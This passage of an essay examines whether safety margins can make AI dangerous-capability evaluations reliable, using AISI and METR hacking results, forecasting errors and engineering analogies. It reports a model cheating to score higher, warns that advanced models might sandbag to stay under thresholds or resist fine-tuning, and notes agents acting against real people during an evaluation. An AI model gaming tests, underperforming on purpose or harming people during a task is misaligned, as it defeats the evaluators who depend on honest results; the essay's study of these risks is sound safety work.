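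In practice the developer won't know the exact size of the gap. It can add the average gap in full and combine only the uncertainty around that average with the other random errors:

allowance = average gap + √(sampling error² + uncertainty in the gap²)

If the gap averages one doubling, give or take half a doubling, the allowance is 1 + √(1² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 doublings, which reduces the time left from 89 days to 78.

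This arithmetic is useful only under five conditions:

- The score and the threshold share a scale on which higher always means more dangerous. Otherwise the distance between them has no clear meaning.
- Past errors of the same kind show how large the factor must be. Otherwise "one doubling" is a guess.
- Capability does not jump past the margin between tests.
- Neither the developer nor the AI model adapts to the line. If they do, the error may grow along with the margin.
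- Evaluators know the main ways to fail, so that the budget includes an entry for each.

### A scale that matches the danger

Engineers compare loads with strengths in the same units, and toxicologists compare doses. In AI, a single scale of danger is an assumption, which Bova and colleagues make in their model of testing. They find tentative support for it in evaluators' expectation that more severe abilities are harder for AI systems to achieve.

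Recent results from METR suggest that one scale is not enough to measure a safety margin. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update in November on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, so a time horizon measured on programming tasks would have been a poor guide to that ability.

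The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, and he thinks this gap is growing. A developer could allow for a constant gap when setting a threshold in test hours. But if Naam is right, a fixed threshold gradually becomes stricter than the developer intended, which is an error on the safe side.

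The more worrying case is a model that scores low and is dangerous anyway. A model trained mainly on biology might have a software horizon of 2 hours and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. Developers can avoid mistaking such a model for a safe one by using a separate scale for each danger. Similarly, Hansson notes that engineers may use one safety factor against bending out of shape and another against metal fatigue.

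A test suite can also be too easy to measure the margin. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a human expert 12 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, even with AISI's low token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. If the threshold were 16 hours, evaluators could use such a suite to show that a weak model was far below it, but not to measure how close a stronger model had come.

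### How much the past can teach

Toxicologists can compare their safety factors with data on hundreds of chemicals, and engineers can investigate a collapse. An AI developer that wanted to be 95% sure its factor was large enough for 95% of models would need 59 past cases in which the factor was large enough and none in which it was too small. The next model would also have to resemble the models in those cases. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget, which suggests that the next model won't resemble them and that a factor based on older models will be too small.

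Forecasts of AI progress have a short track record, and several recent ones were too low. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's forecasts for hacking fell behind during 2026 even though the institute kept raising them. The thezvi newsletter's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about 2 times.

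Misses like these attract more attention than accurate forecasts, and Naam argues that other forecasts were too high. The misses are still a reason for the developer to treat the error in a growth forecast as a possible bias and add it in full, rather than treat it as random scatter.

### The 32-step attack

The clearest test of whether capability can jump past a margin comes from the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". McFadyen and colleagues group the steps into nine milestones, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database.

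In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave results for 10 attempts by each of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished 3 times. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Suppose a developer had treated finishing the attack as the dangerous ability and multiplied the average number of steps by 1.5 as a safety margin. Opus 4.6 would have passed, since 1.5 × 16 is 24, but the next leading model could do the whole attack about two months later. A factor of 2 would have given a warning, because 2 × 16 is 32. A margin could therefore have worked here, but the developer would have had no evidence in February that it needed a factor of 2 instead of 1.5.

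The average also understated the danger, because the best runs matter more to an attacker who can try again. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of the attack in three of its ten runs. It would still have passed with a safety factor of 1.4, because its average of about 22 steps multiplied by 1.4 is only about 31. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6, so the model seems to have either got stuck around the middle or gone a long way.

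With only ten attempts per model, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview by luck about one time in ten even if Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish. The rise from 3 to 6 could also be luck. But the newer version finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished it, so a real improvement is more likely than the rise alone would suggest. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate, so a margin based on one version may not hold for the next.

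Epoch AI collected the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a leap. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and was released without a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reason not to equate a high score with disaster. However, GPT-5.5's results are weak evidence against a jump in the scores, because a second company's model reaching the same level makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

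### From never to always

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

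Eleven successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 76%, by the same calculation that puts an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures. The completion rate rose from an observed zero for a model that METR evaluated in June to at least 76% for one that OpenAI began releasing in September. Adding a margin of 10 or even 50 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score would not have warned a developer that the later model would cross a 60% threshold. AISI had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026).

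Some of the jump may come from counting only complete successes. If a model has to get through 32 equally hard steps and is 90% reliable at each, it has a 3% chance of finishing. At 97% per step the chance is 38%, and at 99% it is 72%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the final result. A developer that tracked the failure rate per step would see it fall from 10% to 3% to 1%, and could apply a factor to that rate. This works less well if one or two steps are much harder than the rest, as the results on the 32-step attack suggest.

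AISI's trend estimates are further evidence that capabilities can grow faster than a safety margin allows for. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A developer that allowed for eight months of growth in November would have planned for the time horizon to double. Under the February estimate, it needed to plan for a 3.3-fold increase.

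Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI had tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this test could show only that the older models' results were consistent with one another. AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one.

### Developers and models that adapt

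People react to safety measures, whereas a pesticide does not become more toxic because a regulator has set a limit for it. Hansson cites research on drivers who went faster or braked later in cars with better brakes. A developer could likewise treat a wide margin as a reason to put less effort into finding the elicitation gap.

A developer can also choose the analysis that gives the result it prefers. Suppose ten analyses of a model's time horizon are equally defensible, their errors are independent, and each is accurate to within a factor of two at 95% confidence. If the developer reports the lowest result, that result will understate the time horizon by about 0.8 doublings on average, which is most of the allowance for sampling error. Real analyses share data, so the understatement would be smaller. The developer can avoid this bias by publishing its method before the test.

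Competition between companies makes this worse. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, it can stop resources for good tests from building up, or keep companies from acting on the results.

When an estimate is close to a threshold, people can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, gave an estimate of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, which can't settle whether the company has reached the doubling in the rate of AI progress that its policy uses to define a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

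An AI model could adapt too. METR (2026) detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating to score higher, but *Safety Cases* warns that more advanced systems might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. A model that knew the threshold and the margin could score low enough to satisfy both, so widening the margin would not help.

One countermeasure is to have experts carry out a harmless substitute for the dangerous task and then fine-tune the model on recordings of their work. If the model still fails, *Safety Cases* counts this as strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the experts' methods. But the paper adds that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the fine-tuning, and that researchers don't yet understand well when this countermeasure works.

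### Ways to fail that nobody listed

Gipiškis and colleagues compiled a long catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI and advise readers not to assume it is complete. They recommend using checklists and experienced specialists to reduce the chance of missing a risk, but accept that no safety process is guaranteed to find every one.

Zero Energy shows that experts can miss a flaw even in a system they built themselves. AISI spent five months on the network with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a wrongly configured router let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the test easier than AISI had intended.

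AISI could still score the result because it had defined success as obtaining the password hash of an administrator account by any method. Developers can also define their thresholds by outcome, but this does not help with an outcome nobody foresaw, such as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's evaluation.

| Condition | Toxicology | Engineering | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold share a scale that always rises with danger | Mostly, with exceptions such as some hormone-like substances | Yes, load and strength have the same units | Partly, because test scores stand in for danger |
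| Past errors show how large the factor must be | Partly, because small harms can go unnoticed | Mostly, because engineers can investigate collapses | Barely, with few cases and fast-changing models |
| Capability or hazard does not jump past the margin between tests | Yes, a chemical's toxicity stays the same | Mostly, since loads and wear tend to change slowly | Not for hacking in 2026 |
| Nobody adapts to the line | Mostly, though manufacturers can choose small studies | Partly, since users may take more risks | Doubtful for developers, unknown for future models |
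| Main ways to fail are known | Partly, since studies miss some effects | Mostly, for familiar structures | Partly for known attacks, poorly for new ones |

Toxicology also falls short in several rows, but a chemical stays the same while regulators collect better data and correct the factor. By the time anyone has the data to confirm that a factor was large enough for one generation of AI models, it may be too small for newer ones.

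### Far below the threshold

The strongest argument for margins is that most of these problems matter little when a model is far enough below the danger threshold. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. Developers can show how far below the threshold a model is by testing it on easier versions of a dangerous task.

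A model with a measured time horizon of one minute is a factor of 960, or nearly ten doublings, below the same 16-hour threshold. Changing how METR counted cheating raised GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate at least 24-fold, and AISI's larger token budget raised a time horizon about sevenfold. If the one-minute model's horizon were underestimated by 24 times and then by another 7, its true horizon would be 168 minutes. At 89 days per doubling, it would still take more than seven months to reach 16 hours.

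The developer of a model far behind the leading ones doesn't need to know whether the right safety margin is a factor of 10 or 100. It also doesn't need a precise scale, as long as no model that weak is dangerous. Developers can therefore reasonably skip the full set of tests on these models, which frees evaluators to work on the models that need attention.

*Safety Cases* rates this kind of argument as potentially strong, but the paper dates from March 2024, when evaluations suggested that no AI system could develop a biological weapon by itself or escape to an unmonitored server. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rely on such a margin for the models they have since put under stronger safeguards as a precaution.

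A safety margin is also harder to rely on when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it then has to cover every improvement anyone will ever make to the model, rather than only those made before the next test. A margin measured for one danger also does not provide assurance about a different danger.

### Barriers instead of a larger factor

No safety factor is large enough to cover a danger missing from the list or a model that hides its abilities. Engineers handle such uncertainties by using several independent barriers. For an AI model, these could include training it to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier that blocks dangerous exchanges, checks on who gets access, and the defences of any company that is attacked. None of them requires the developer to know exactly how capable the model is.

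The strength of these barriers is much less certain than the models' capabilities. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their safeguards switched off and no human defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", which refers to capability. In the real world, an attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, gain access to the network and avoid the people watching it. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

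The barriers also have to be independent, which is difficult when one company builds most of them. Suppose refusals, a classifier and account checks each let through one attack in ten. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attackers have stolen the weights and can run the model without any of these barriers. The chance that an attack gets through then rises to about 1.1%, and a fourth barrier of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The target's own defences would still work after a theft, so spending money on them, or on protecting the weights, would reduce the risk more than adding another classifier.

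Hansson describes two other engineering practices that need no estimate of the danger. One is to remove a hazard instead of guarding against it, as when builders use fireproof materials. The other is to make a system stop by itself when something goes wrong, as with the handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep.

AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking evaluation, because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. An automatic stop would go further by ending any run in which an agent contacts an outside system or the monitoring fails.

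Adding a barrier can make people careless about the others, as the *Titanic*'s owners were about lifeboats. A developer with a good classifier might test less thoroughly and so be slower to notice when the classifier is no longer enough.

### Testing again and watching for trouble

Retesting shortens the period of growth a margin has to cover, but developers can't always keep to a schedule. After the incident in its own evaluation, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests in August and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. In two months, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows by about 60%. A margin should allow for at least one missed or late test.

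The tests also go out of date. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a team whose test takes as long to build should expect the best models' time horizon to double before it finishes. The team would do better to design the test for that longer horizon from the start.

Monitoring after release can reveal dangers that the tests missed, but it helps only if somebody acts on the findings. *Safety Cases* recommends that outside auditors watch whether the developer's safety case, its argument that the system is safe, still holds, and that regulators withdraw approval if it does not. It also proposes that independent experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to weigh against the safety case. People who are paid to find dangers are more likely to find one that was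 missed than a developer hoping to release a product. Risk cases would be expensive, since the paper recommends putting at least as much expert effort into them as into safety cases.

Withdrawing approval helps only while people can't get the same ability elsewhere. In July, AISI estimated that the open-weight model it tested was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability half a year after release, anyone may already be able to download another model that has it.
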